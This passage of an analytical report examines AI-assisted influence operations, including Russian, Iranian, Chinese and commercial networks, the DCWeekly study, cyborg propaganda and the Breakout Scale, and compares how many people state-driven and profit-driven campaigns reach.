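In one report, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had impersonated the regional education authority in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported on one such event at a school. A Polish news story about the event then led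 a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

OpenAI gave the operation five out of six on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. That was higher than any operation it had disrupted before. The press coverage supports the operators' story, but they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. If the story is true, their biggest success came from a forged email, which they could have written without AI.

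OpenAI did not formally attribute the campaign, but saw signs of a connection to Politology. Politology is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. A month earlier, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had linked one of its users to Politology. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who ran the daily output of a local radio station. Wagner had created and funded the station, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

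This operator also used AI to manage staff. Claude wrote pro-Russian scripts and posts, and drew up job descriptions, a dismissal procedure and contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scores had a political component, the operator gave that component a neutral name and kept using it. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

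Other Russian operators exploited people's trust in academics. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute's website listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Much of the academic work on the site appeared to be copied and credited to the wrong people. Fraudsters who copy real doctors to sell eye drops use much the same method.

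### DCWeekly before and after AI

It is usually hard to tell what AI adds to a state-driven operation, because investigators seldom know what its operators could do without AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) could make this comparison for DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Their study, published in *PNAS Nexus*, is separate from the interview study by Daepp and colleagues, which has the same main title, *Generative Propaganda*.

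In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly as part of a Russian influence operation. Its operators invented its journalists and took most of its articles from other outlets. These articles made the site look like a real newspaper, which helped the operators plant false stories about Ukraine. In one, they claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the claim on social media.

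Until September 2023 the operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site. On 20 September the wording became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others ended with leftover model output, such as an explanation that the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. The operators also used AI to score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help them choose.

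The researchers used these mistakes to date the switch, then compared articles from before and after it in a set of 22,889 that the site posted between April and November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as before. The site had been unusually quiet in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out that other changes at the same time, such as hiring more people, contributed to the increase.

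The researchers also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it was spread among them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article mixes more topics. The average rose about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45. The score measures variety within articles, so a newspaper that published one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would have an average of zero.

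The change in sources is better evidence. With AI, the operators could translate Russian state media and rewrite Fox News stories in the tone they wanted, so they no longer had to find articles that already had the right slant. The researchers also found more coverage of guns and crime after the switch, even after accounting for the wars in Ukraine and Israel, but couldn't tell whether the operators intended the increase.

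To test persuasion, the researchers surveyed 880 American adults. They randomly selected ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, then asked respondents who had read an article whether they agreed with its main claim. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents also found the website about equally credible in both periods.

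This is a fairly demanding test for a 2023 model, because the older articles were copies of work by experienced partisan writers. The operators got far more articles with no clear loss of persuasiveness. But the survey measured the effect on people whom researchers had asked to read the articles, not how many people read DCWeekly on their own. The AI articles were also mostly background for the planted stories, which the operators prepared more carefully. DCWeekly's extra articles mainly made it look busier, whereas a content farm that published 2.4 times as much could hope to earn more from the extra views.

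### Influence for hire

A political client can pay someone else to run an operation, and OpenAI's Iranian case may be an example. The operators invented seven journalists and used their names to offer editors long articles in English about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write the emails to editors and draft internal reports. Between July 2025 and October 2026, around a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles.

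Some of these outlets had real editors to deceive. NPR, citing NBC News, reports that the British-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. One persona also posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher who also worked on the DCWeekly study, told NPR that AI was not just a shortcut for the Iranians but also helped them write English that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets.

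OpenAI thought the activity looked like a for-hire campaign by a commercial firm. It could not identify the firm, so the evidence does not establish that the seven journalists were a state-driven operation.

Anthropic had more success tracing a network of about 70 fake news sites, which it linked to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites posed as independent local newsrooms and credited their articles to invented journalists. The operators used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, often by rewriting real reporting. They also ran a matching X account for each site and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments.

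The network had no consistent politics. The operators sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, and they added political angles to stories that had none. Anthropic concluded that the network supported whoever was paying at the time, but it could not confirm any customer's identity, so this conclusion rests largely on the pattern of the articles. A farm that wanted clicks from both sides could produce a similar pattern.

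The best evidence of a client concerns the Democratic Republic of Congo. The sites published 318 articles about the country, which typically supported its government's position on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, several sites posted almost identical articles about the dispute within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for different regions. In the network's first weeks, most of the fake personas following its X accounts were also tied to the country. This suggests a client with an interest in the conflict, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed the work. The 318 articles were fewer than 4% of the total, so such a client would not explain the rest.

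In Malaysia, a seller offered a platform for running an entire election campaign. Anthropic traced the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that marketed it as "military-grade". The platform's operators used Claude to help build software that combined census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, often through disputes about race, religion and royalty. They also had roughly a thousand fake X accounts, a fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse" and fabricated intelligence files about an opposition politician.

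A customer could choose how many artificial views a post or account should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account. The request does not show that he or anyone in his office knew about it. The company offering this service had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

Commercial firms can also be behind Chinese and Russian operations. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had traced posts opposing American data centres to a Chinese technology company with several contracts from regional governments. The operators posed as Americans on X and YouTube. The contracts make official involvement plausible, but the company could have acted on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation aimed at Africa and the United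 Kingdom that looked like the work of a marketing company.

Democratic governments are also interested in buying such services. Biddle (2025), in *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to "Suppress Dissenting Arguments"*, reported on a list of technology that US Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, hoped to buy within five to seven years. One item called for a contractor to provide AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with little supervision, "to increase the scale of influence operations". The command wanted to use them to influence foreign audiences and suppress opposing arguments, because it believed military staff could not keep up with events online.

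The command's spokesperson, Dan Lessard, confirmed that it was pursuing AI tools but said humans would oversee them and make the decisions. He also said its online influence work follows American law and does not target the American public. US law and Pentagon policy generally prohibit military propaganda aimed at Americans, though a post written for foreigners can easily reach Americans too. The document is evidence that the command wanted such a system, but not that it bought or used one. The French and Turkish firms, by contrast, had working networks when Anthropic found them.

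### Real users with AI-written opinions

A contractor does not always need fake accounts. Some of the Indian operators in the study by Daepp and colleagues paid people to post, and software can now organise this on a larger scale. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda", in which many real, verified people post AI-written messages designed to fit a centrally chosen line.

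Suppose a campaign wants to oppose a tax bill. An organiser enters the instruction in an app, which alerts thousands of supporters. AI writes a different message for each supporter, perhaps using the person's background and earlier posts to imitate their style. The supporter can publish it with a couple of taps. Other users see what looks like a spontaneous wave of opinion. Researchers used to catch such campaigns by looking for identical posts, but these posts have little wording in common.

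Cyborg propaganda uses real people, unlike AI personas, but misleads audiences about who chose and wrote the message. Caleb Chan's ghost creators fell somewhere between the two, since they showed their own faces but hid that someone else supplied their words.

Part of the evidence for cyborg propaganda comes from companies' marketing, such as Greenfly's offer to "synchronize an army of advocates". Kunst and colleagues treat such material only as evidence of what companies claim they can do. They have firmer evidence for LogiVote, a platform that writes individual comments for users to post on their own accounts. Investigative reporters confirmed that it had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal, and found that it was marketing itself to campaigns across the political spectrum.

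They also discuss leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with a "Smart Propaganda System". The system builds psychological profiles of political targets and produces content in bulk. The documents describe campaigns against Hong Kong's 2020 protest movement and around Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy shows that AI-assisted propaganda is now sold commercially, but profiling targets and generating content do not by themselves require real volunteers, so LogiVote is the clearer example of the practice Kunst and colleagues define.

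Political parties have long given supporters leaflets and slogans, and many people would see nothing wrong with an app that helps them write a post. Kunst and colleagues accept that such tools could help ordinary citizens combine their influence against richer and better-organised interests, but they worry that citizens become mouthpieces for an organiser hidden from everyone else. The secrecy seems to be the stronger objection, because people reading a friend's post about a tax bill can't tell that an app wrote it, whereas passers-by at a rally can tell from the matching placards that the people holding them belong to a campaign.

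### Platform money for political actors

Political actors who already have an audience can apply for the same payments as any other creator. But if they are under government sanctions, the platform may be breaking the law by paying them.

Between June 2025 and July 2026, the organisation What To Fix repeatedly warned Meta about 11 accounts. The accounts appeared to be affiliated with pro-Russian actors on the European Union's sanctions list for foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), the EU's term for foreign influence operations. What To Fix's *Meta Still Allows Accounts Affiliated with EU-Sanctioned FIMI Actors to Access Monetization* (2026) reports that four of the 11 still showed public signs of access to Meta's payment tools on 20 July 2026. By then the organisation had emailed Meta's executives and press office, reported the accounts on the platform, published its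 findings and sent formal notices under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

Meta replied on 22 July that it was committed to complying with EU and other sanctions laws and continuously took steps to do so. According to What To Fix, Meta did not substantively address the findings or answer any of the questions.

The public signs suggest that an account could earn money, but they do not show that Meta paid it anything. If each of the 11 accounts earned the average Facebook payment of about $15 a month, together they would earn less than $2,000 a year, though a successful page can earn far more.

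EU sanctions of this type generally forbid making funds or other economic resources available, directly or indirectly, to listed people and organisations, so the legal question does not depend only on whether Meta sent money. What To Fix argues that authorities could also look at the agreement to pay an account, its right to earnings and any accumulated balance. They would first have to establish how each account was connected to a sanctioned person or organisation, since an account run by an admirer would be a different matter from one that the sanctioned person controls. If they found a breach, Meta could face administrative or criminal penalties.

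Meta could also face penalties under the Digital Services Act if regulators decided that it had handled the warnings carelessly. Carelessness might be easier to show than a breach of sanctions law, because regulators would have a year of emails and notices to examine and would not need to prove that a particular payment reached a particular person.

### Government themes that attract viewers

A commercial creator can help a government without having any contact with it. AI-generated videos praising Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, may be an example. They spread widely in 2025 and included songs falsely credited to American stars such as R. Kelly. Traoré has expelled French troops and moved closer to Russia, so the videos suit Russian interests. But he is also popular with many young people across Africa, which gives anyone with a YouTube channel a commercial reason to make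 videos about him.

The message of such a video therefore cannot show whether Russia was behind it. Evidence of a Russian connection would have to come from payments, instructions or shared accounts. Advertising income would not rule out a connection, because a creator who works for a state can also earn money from a platform.

The "Malaysia Pulse" site shows another way commercial operators can end up spreading state material. It republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and removed any sign of their source. Someone may have paid for this, but a fake news site also needs a constant supply of articles, and state media publish many that are free to read.

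AI-generated protest videos can likewise serve commercial or political ends. The TikTok operators Maldita described made theirs to gain followers and sell accounts. In April 2026, DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* described at least 25 accounts whose videos showed angry crowds that did not exist and urged Moldovans to join a real protest on 25 March against the governing party and President Maia Sandu, who favour closer ties with the EU.

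Most of the accounts had the same or nearly the same profile picture, showing Moldova's coat of arms and the label "Moldovan sovereigntists". DFRLab divided them into "seeder" accounts, which published the videos, and accounts that amplified them. Locally known influencers with anti-EU and pro-Russian views then reshared or copied the calls to protest, which spread them to the influencers' established audiences. The seeders had named several of these influencers in their first posts in February, perhaps to get their attention.

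The 25 accounts had 158,556 followers in total, and views of individual protest videos ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. On 12 March, a new account began posting similar videos, mainly in Russian, and drew more than 140,000 views within seven days. But no protest took place on 25 March. DFRLab thought the date might have been a test of whether the network could mobilise people, though the evidence would also fit a real attempt to organise a protest that failed to draw a crowd.

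Several details point to a political aim. Many of the accounts had been posting AI-generated anti-EU material for some time, and they named a date for people to act, whereas the operators Maldita described moved between countries as the news changed. Moldova is also not on the published lists of countries where TikTok's Creator Rewards programme is available, so an account registered there could not earn money from it, although an operator could have disguised the account's location.

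DFRLab did not name a sponsor. The messages broadly favoured Russia, but they also accused the pro-Russian Socialist Party of secretly working with the government. That accusation could have come from a rival pro-Russian group or from an operator in Moscow who had lost patience with the Socialists. The influencers may simply have agreed with the videos. Moldovan police treated the campaign as a possible attempt to destabilise the country, a judgement about its likely effect that does not identify who ran it.

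### Revenue and reports to a sponsor

A profit-driven operator finds out quickly whether a post worked, because the platform counts the views and pays accordingly. Describing the post well does not change the payment. In a state-driven operation, workers often have to explain their results to a superior who may have little other information.

AI companies have seen a lot of this reporting because operators ask chatbots to help with it. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes accounts that produced posts in bulk on subjects important to China and also drafted internal performance reviews. One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), which carries NPR's reporting, adds that another Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write marketing material about its own work. OpenAI's *June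 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to write and polish work reports and to write code that automated logging in to several platforms.

Operators can exaggerate in such reports. The Russians who took credit for events they had not caused were presumably trying to impress whoever read their reports. A sponsor can check whether a newspaper article exists, but will find it much harder to check who was responsible for it. AI also makes the reports quicker to write, so a long, detailed one is weaker evidence of hard work than it used to be.

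Contractors have a similar incentive because they want clients to renew. The software for the Malaysian campaign tracked the likes and views that its fake accounts generated. For one senior official's account, it recorded figures in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify. A content farm would gain little from artificial views because platforms try to pay only for real ones, but a contractor can report them to a client and charge for the work.

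A sponsor may also have good reason to ignore audience size. The Polish politician's comment about Bandera had no advertising value, but someone who wanted to set Poles against Ukrainians might value it more than a million views of an AI soldier. That sponsor would have less use for Emily Hart's 20 million views, most of which presumably came from people who wanted to look at a pretty nurse.

Changes in public opinion are harder to measure than press coverage or views. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion. This uncertainty matters little to a farm, which gets paid whether or not viewers change their minds. A sponsor who wants to change minds would need surveys or experiments to learn whether the campaign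 worked, and the farm's operators have little reason to suggest them.

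## How many people each kind of operation reaches

A farm that earns money from views needs viewers, so one would expect farms to reach more people than state-driven operations do. Most published figures are consistent with this, but few of them count people, and investigators choose which farms to report on very differently from how platforms choose which state operations to disclose.

### From views to people

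Views can outnumber the people reached, because someone who sees 20 posts adds 20 views. In *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, written for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) counted 274 million views on X for 34 false claims about France and Germany. The article's subtitle mistakes those views for people, referring to "hundreds of millions of viewers".

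A rough conversion from views to people is:

people = V(1 − b) / f

V is the number of views, b is the share that came from bots, and f is the average number of views per human viewer. If a tenth of the 274 million views came from bots, then about 12 million people saw the claims at an average of 20 views each, or about 49 million at an average of five. X has not published the real values of b and f, so these are only illustrations.

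Follower counts can understate how many people an operation reaches. During the 2026 Iran war, a network of 23 pro-Iranian accounts on X had slightly less than a million followers, but its posts drew an average of 27.6 million views a day. Followers alone could have produced that figure only if each of them had seen about 28 posts every day. X was evidently recommending the posts to many other people.

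Anyone can buy likes and comments, so they don't reliably show that people cared about a post. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-linked centre in Latvia, bought fake engagement for non-political posts they had created, to see whether platforms would catch it. Small Wars Journal quotes the centre's conclusion that such manipulation is still cheap and easy to obtain.

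### The Breakout Scale

Audiences are hard to count, so investigators often rate how far an operation has spread instead. *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo's 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, divides influence operations into six categories.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
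| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat its material |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Researchers can apply the scale as soon as they find an operation, using evidence that others can check. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that they don't have to measure whether anyone's behaviour changed. They also don't have to count the people it reached. A video that five million people watched within one community on one platform would be in Category One, while a claim that 50,000 people saw would be in Category Five if a senator repeated it.

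Investigators rarely apply the scale to profit-driven farms, though some of these farms would score highly. Reform UK politicians engaged with posts from the Sri Lankan network, which might put it in Category Five, the same category as the Russian operation in Latin America.

Ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI originally put the Russian operation "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with several British websites. Researchers, including those at VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

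The scale works least well for operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* gives the example of a firm that used Claude to run fake personas for paying clients. Anthropic, which found the operation in 2025, said such cases called for a way to assess relationship building and integration into communities. An operator who spends a year befriending the members of one local group may influence them a lot and still rank in Category One.

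### The 26 YouTube channels

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026, describes one of the largest audiences reported for AI-generated political content. It covers 26 channels that posted in Russian and English, mainly about the war in Ukraine. Together they had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views and 1,965,892 subscribers.

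Most of the videos had AI voices, and five channels used AI newsreaders at digital desks. The operators mixed summaries of real news with invented events. On 2 January 2026, for example, a channel called Expert News falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv.

DFRLab had good reasons to treat the channels as connected. Near-identical videos appeared on different channels, and some videos on one channel still carried another's branding. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later restarted together. Several also changed subject together, moving from Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025 to Ukraine, and some later turned to Iran.

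The researchers thought the operators were rotating subjects to see which drew the most engagement, much as the young men in Veles had done. A government with an interest in the Caucasus would have less reason to drop the subject when the news moved on, although its priorities can change too. The commercial explanation is therefore more likely. YouTube showed advertisements on the channels' videos, but nobody outside the company knows whether it paid the channels through its Partner Program.

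One of the 26 channels had more than a billion views, over half the total. That leaves roughly 800 million for the other 25, or about 32 million each on average. One channel, possibly the same one, had more than a million subscribers. The others averaged fewer than 39,000, and the smallest had 13.

The total also includes every view since each channel was created. The oldest channel dates from 2007, but the network has been active only since the summer of 2025. DFRLab suspected that the older channels were ordinary ones that someone later turned into content farms. If an operator bought a channel that already had 900 million views from music videos, the total would include them all. The study does not give the age of the billion-view channel, so AI-generated videos could account for most of the 1.8 billion views or only a small part. Counting only the views of videos posted since mid-2025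 would give a much better figure.

Other networks of this type have had far smaller audiences. In 2025, DFRLab studied AI-generated news channels aimed at Canadians. The channels drew just over five million views before YouTube removed most of them. In *Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK’s Prime Minister and Government*, Smith and Maitland (2025) found 73 TikTok accounts with thousands of fake videos of Keir Starmer announcing policies such as exorbitant new taxes. The accounts were apparently run for profit, and some of the videos had more than 500,000 views each.

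### State-driven operations with small audiences

Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, is a pro-Russian operation that imitates news organisations such as the BBC and Euronews. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) identified about 300 of its accounts active on X, Bluesky and TikTok in the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, and Bluesky and TikTok had removed more than 90%.

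Bots probably supplied most or all of the engagement on X and TikTok. One group of bots on X made all its reposts of a post within the same minute, and one TikTok video had nearly ten times as many likes as views. Posts on Bluesky, where ISD detected no bots, averaged less than one like, which is probably the best indication of how many real people were interested. One TikTok account got nearly 300,000 views, but with so much artificial activity it is hard to know how many came from real people.

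Meta publishes follower counts for the influence operations it removes. Ten of the networks in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, had links to people or organisations in Russia or Iran. Their Facebook pages and Instagram accounts had about 497,000 followers in total, counting some people more than once. The Sri Lankan network's Facebook pages alone had nearly three times as many.

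The audiences of the ten networks varied widely. The largest belonged to an operation in France and Spain whose freelancers were probably working for Russians. Its 24 pages, aimed at France and several African countries, had about 184,200 followers. The International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that claimed to be in Israel, had about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram after spending around $6,400 on advertisements there, or at least about $16 for each follower the advertisements brought in. Its operators had more followers on Telegram, where OpenAI found that their channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each.

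Political contractors can have larger followings. Meta removed an influence-for-hire network in Israel with about 280,000 followers, but the network included clusters of automated accounts meant to boost the main ones. The operators called this tactic "Mother-Child".

Chinese operations have often been even less successful. In one that OpenAI rated Category Two, the only replies to a post often came from other accounts in the same network. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* reports that the 2026 posts against American data centres were rated Category One. According to The Decoder, none of the first cases OpenAI published, in May 2024, rose above Category Two, including the long-running Chinese operation Spamouflage.

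Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* covers a broader set of accounts that shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material, had no open government affiliation, and were either automated or misrepresented themselves. According to VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, the typical account received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. An average of 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and received 17 to 22 engagements per post. The Vietnamese pages that Lavigne and colleagues studied averaged about 270 engagements per post, but they were on Facebook, where people may engage more readily.

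### Storm-1516

The Russian operation Storm-1516 is a large exception. Its operators invent scandals about politicians, publish them on fake news sites or in staged videos, and spread them through accounts on X. Western officials believe Russian military intelligence backs it, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg counted more than 190 of the operation's stories since August 2023. One X account with over 630,000 followers had shared almost 60 of them.

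The 274 million views that Huet and colleagues counted were all for Storm-1516 stories, an average of about eight million per claim. A story that used forged emails to link Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein drew 20.4 million views, enough for the French foreign ministry to rebut it on X. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* mentions one post about Maia Sandu with at least 2.3 million views.

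DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) gives enough detail to test such figures. In a sample of 15 campaigns against the Armenian government, 475 posts on X drew 149.5 million views, an average of roughly 315,000 each. The posts received only 175,781 interactions, or about 1.2 per thousand views. The network of 23 pro-Iranian accounts received about 22 likes and reposts per thousand views.

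A low interaction rate may mean that bots supplied many of the views, or that X showed the posts to real people who scrolled past. The researchers could not tell which. The rate also varied between stories. A false claim that the prime minister's wife was dating a Muslim man drew about four interactions per thousand views, more than three times the average. Gossip may be easier to react to than the most-viewed story, which was about handing over territory.

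It is even less clear how many Armenians saw the posts. About 91% of the posts were in English, and only two of the 15 campaigns used Armenian. DFRLab concluded that the campaigns aimed to influence how outsiders saw Armenia. The 149.5 million figure is therefore a very poor measure of how many Armenian voters they reached.

Storm-1516's operators probably bought some of this audience, but in a different sense from Operation Overload's. VIGINUM reported that they paid social media accounts directly to post their stories. Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) found in *Hungary for more?* that the campaign around Hungary's 2026 election used influencers who were probably paid, as well as a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. DFRLab found at least seven of that network's accounts promoting the Armenian stories too.

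An influencer with real followers can show a story to real people, even if the post is a disguised advertisement, while fake likes from a bot network reach nobody. Published totals usually combine the two. The totals also make it harder to tell which kind of operation a view belongs to, since a state may have paid for the story while the owner of the account that spread it only wanted the fee.

### The pro-Iranian networks

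The 23 accounts were one of two networks described in ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). ISD named the networks BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War. In the first month of the war, posts from BRICS4CLICKS drew more than 772 million views, and posts from Verified4War drew more than 370 million. Many of the accounts posed as news outlets and shared AI-generated videos of missile strikes and captured American soldiers.

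At least 80% of each network's reposts were of posts by other accounts in the same network, which would have made the posts look more popular than they were. But accounts with more than 50,000 followers shared or replied to the networks' posts thousands of times, and ISD's analysts kept finding the posts in their recommended feeds. A large part of the audience was therefore probably human.

ISD could not tell whether the operators were motivated by money or ideology. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared posts from BRICS4CLICKS, but ISD found no other sign of state backing. Verified4War asked followers questions such as "do you stand with Iran", a tactic also seen with the AI soldiers, and most accounts in both networks had bought the subscription that X requires to earn money there. A propagandist might also buy it, because X gives subscribers' posts more visibility.

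### The figures side by side

The table shows total views divided by the number of accounts. The Armenian campaigns can't have had more accounts than posts, so dividing their views by the 475 posts gives a minimum for the average views per account.

| Operation | Likely motive | Platform | Period | Accounts | Views | Views per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest videos (Maldita) | Profit | TikTok | To January 2026 | 550 | 89 million | 162,000 |
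| AI soldiers (Tuquero) | Probably profit | TikTok, Facebook, YouTube | To April 2026 | 11 | 24.9 million | 2.3 million |
| War news channels (DFRLab) | Probably profit | YouTube | Lifetime, to March 2026 | 26 | 1.8 billion | 69 million |
| The same, without the largest | Probably profit | YouTube | Lifetime, to March 2026 | 25 | About 800 million | About 32 million |
| BRICS4CLICKS (ISD) | Unknown | X | 28 February to 27 March 2026 | 23 | 772 million | 34 million |
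| Verified4War (ISD) | Unknown | X | 28 February to 27 March 2026 | 18 | 370 million | 21 million |
| Storm-1516 on Armenia (DFRLab) | State | X | Within June 2025 to June 2026 | At most 475 | 149.5 million | At least 315,000 |
| Stop News newsreader (OpenAI) | Probably state | YouTube | Lifetime, to 2025 | 1 | 255,000 | 255,000 |

BRICS4CLICKS averaged 34 million views per account in a month. The 25 smaller YouTube channels would have averaged about 3.6 million a month each, roughly a tenth as many, if they had gained all their views in the nine months after June 2025. But these rows don't form a ranking, because a view on X usually represents less attention than a view on YouTube. X counts a view when it shows someone a post, whereas YouTube counts one only when a video plays.

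The researchers also counted different things. Maldita included only protest videos, and the Armenian figure covers only posts about particular stories. An account that spread one of those stories may have had millions more views on other posts.

A fairer comparison would keep the platform and format the same. The Stop News operators used an AI newsreader on YouTube, as several of the war news channels did. Their 50 videos averaged 5,100 views, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them more widely. Videos across the war news channels ranged from fewer than ten views to millions, but without an average for those channels' AI videos, this comparison is also incomplete.

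### Do profit-driven farms reach more people?

Farms that fail to find real viewers earn little and tend to close, but a state-driven operation with a budget can continue with hardly any audience, as the Burke Institute did. Over time, the surviving farms should therefore have larger audiences.

There are probably many more farms as well. Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated engagement bait to find victims for gift-card fraud. The largest influence operation in the same report had 1,263 accounts and pages. Most of the 500,000 accounts and pages may have had few followers, but a state-driven operation with so many fewer would need extremely popular ones to reach as many people.

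However, the known cases are a biased sample. ISD's analysts found the pro-Iranian networks because X was already recommending their posts. Journalists have little reason to write about a farm that nobody watches, whereas Meta and OpenAI report state-driven operations that had only a few hundred followers at the time of removal. Wanless (2020) pointed out in *On Disinformation* that most of what is known about influence operations comes from the companies' own data. When OpenAI published its first cases in 2024, Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against relying too heavily on them.

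This bias alone could produce a large difference. Suppose that, among both farms and state-driven operations, nine in ten reach 10,000 people and the tenth reaches ten million. If journalists report on only the biggest farms and platforms report on every state-driven operation, the reported farms will average ten million people and the state-driven operations about one million.

The bias may also change over time. ISD recommended that researchers stop publicising Operation Overload unless it gains real engagement or changes its tactics, because coverage can make it look more important than it is. This is sensible, but if others follow the advice, the average state-driven operation in published research will seem to reach more people even if nothing else changes.

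Counting social media views also misses some of the ways states reach people. NPR reports that, among the campaigns OpenAI examined in October 2026, those that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The table doesn't count people who read an Iranian operator's article on a real news site.

Politicians can spread a story even further. Meduza reports that JD Vance, then a senator, repeated Storm-1516's false story about yachts when explaining why he opposed more aid for Ukraine. EDMO's *Storm-1516* notes that Western politicians, especially on the far right, have sometimes passed on the operation's stories. A content farm would gain little from this unless the politician linked to its page.

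Profit-driven farms probably reach more people in total than state-driven operations do, mainly because there are so many of them. It is much less certain that a typical farm reaches more people than a typical state-driven operation, and Storm-1516 has clearly reached more than most known farms. The comparison also depends on the motive behind the pro-Iranian networks. Their operators ran two of the most successful farms on record if they wanted money, but if Iran was paying them, the largest state-driven audience in the table would be many times bigger than it is now.

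### Reach and persuasion

How much an operation changes opinion depends on how many people it reaches and what share of them it persuades. A video that reaches ten million people and persuades one in 10,000 changes 1,000 minds, as does an article that reaches 5,000 people and persuades a fifth of them. Comparing only views would make the video look 2,000 times as important.

People in the DCWeekly survey read whole articles, and the social media experiments changed entire feeds, so neither can show the effect of a single post seen during ordinary use. Researchers therefore can't use Storm-1516's view counts to estimate how many people changed their minds.

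Election results don't settle the question either. Storm-1516 produced several dozen fake stories about Hungary before its 2026 election, and Murray and colleagues found that the campaign attacked the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and his party. Magyar won, so the campaign didn't decide the result in Russia's favour, but it may still have won some votes for Viktor Orbán, the defeated prime minister. It could also have lost him votes if people resented the interference.

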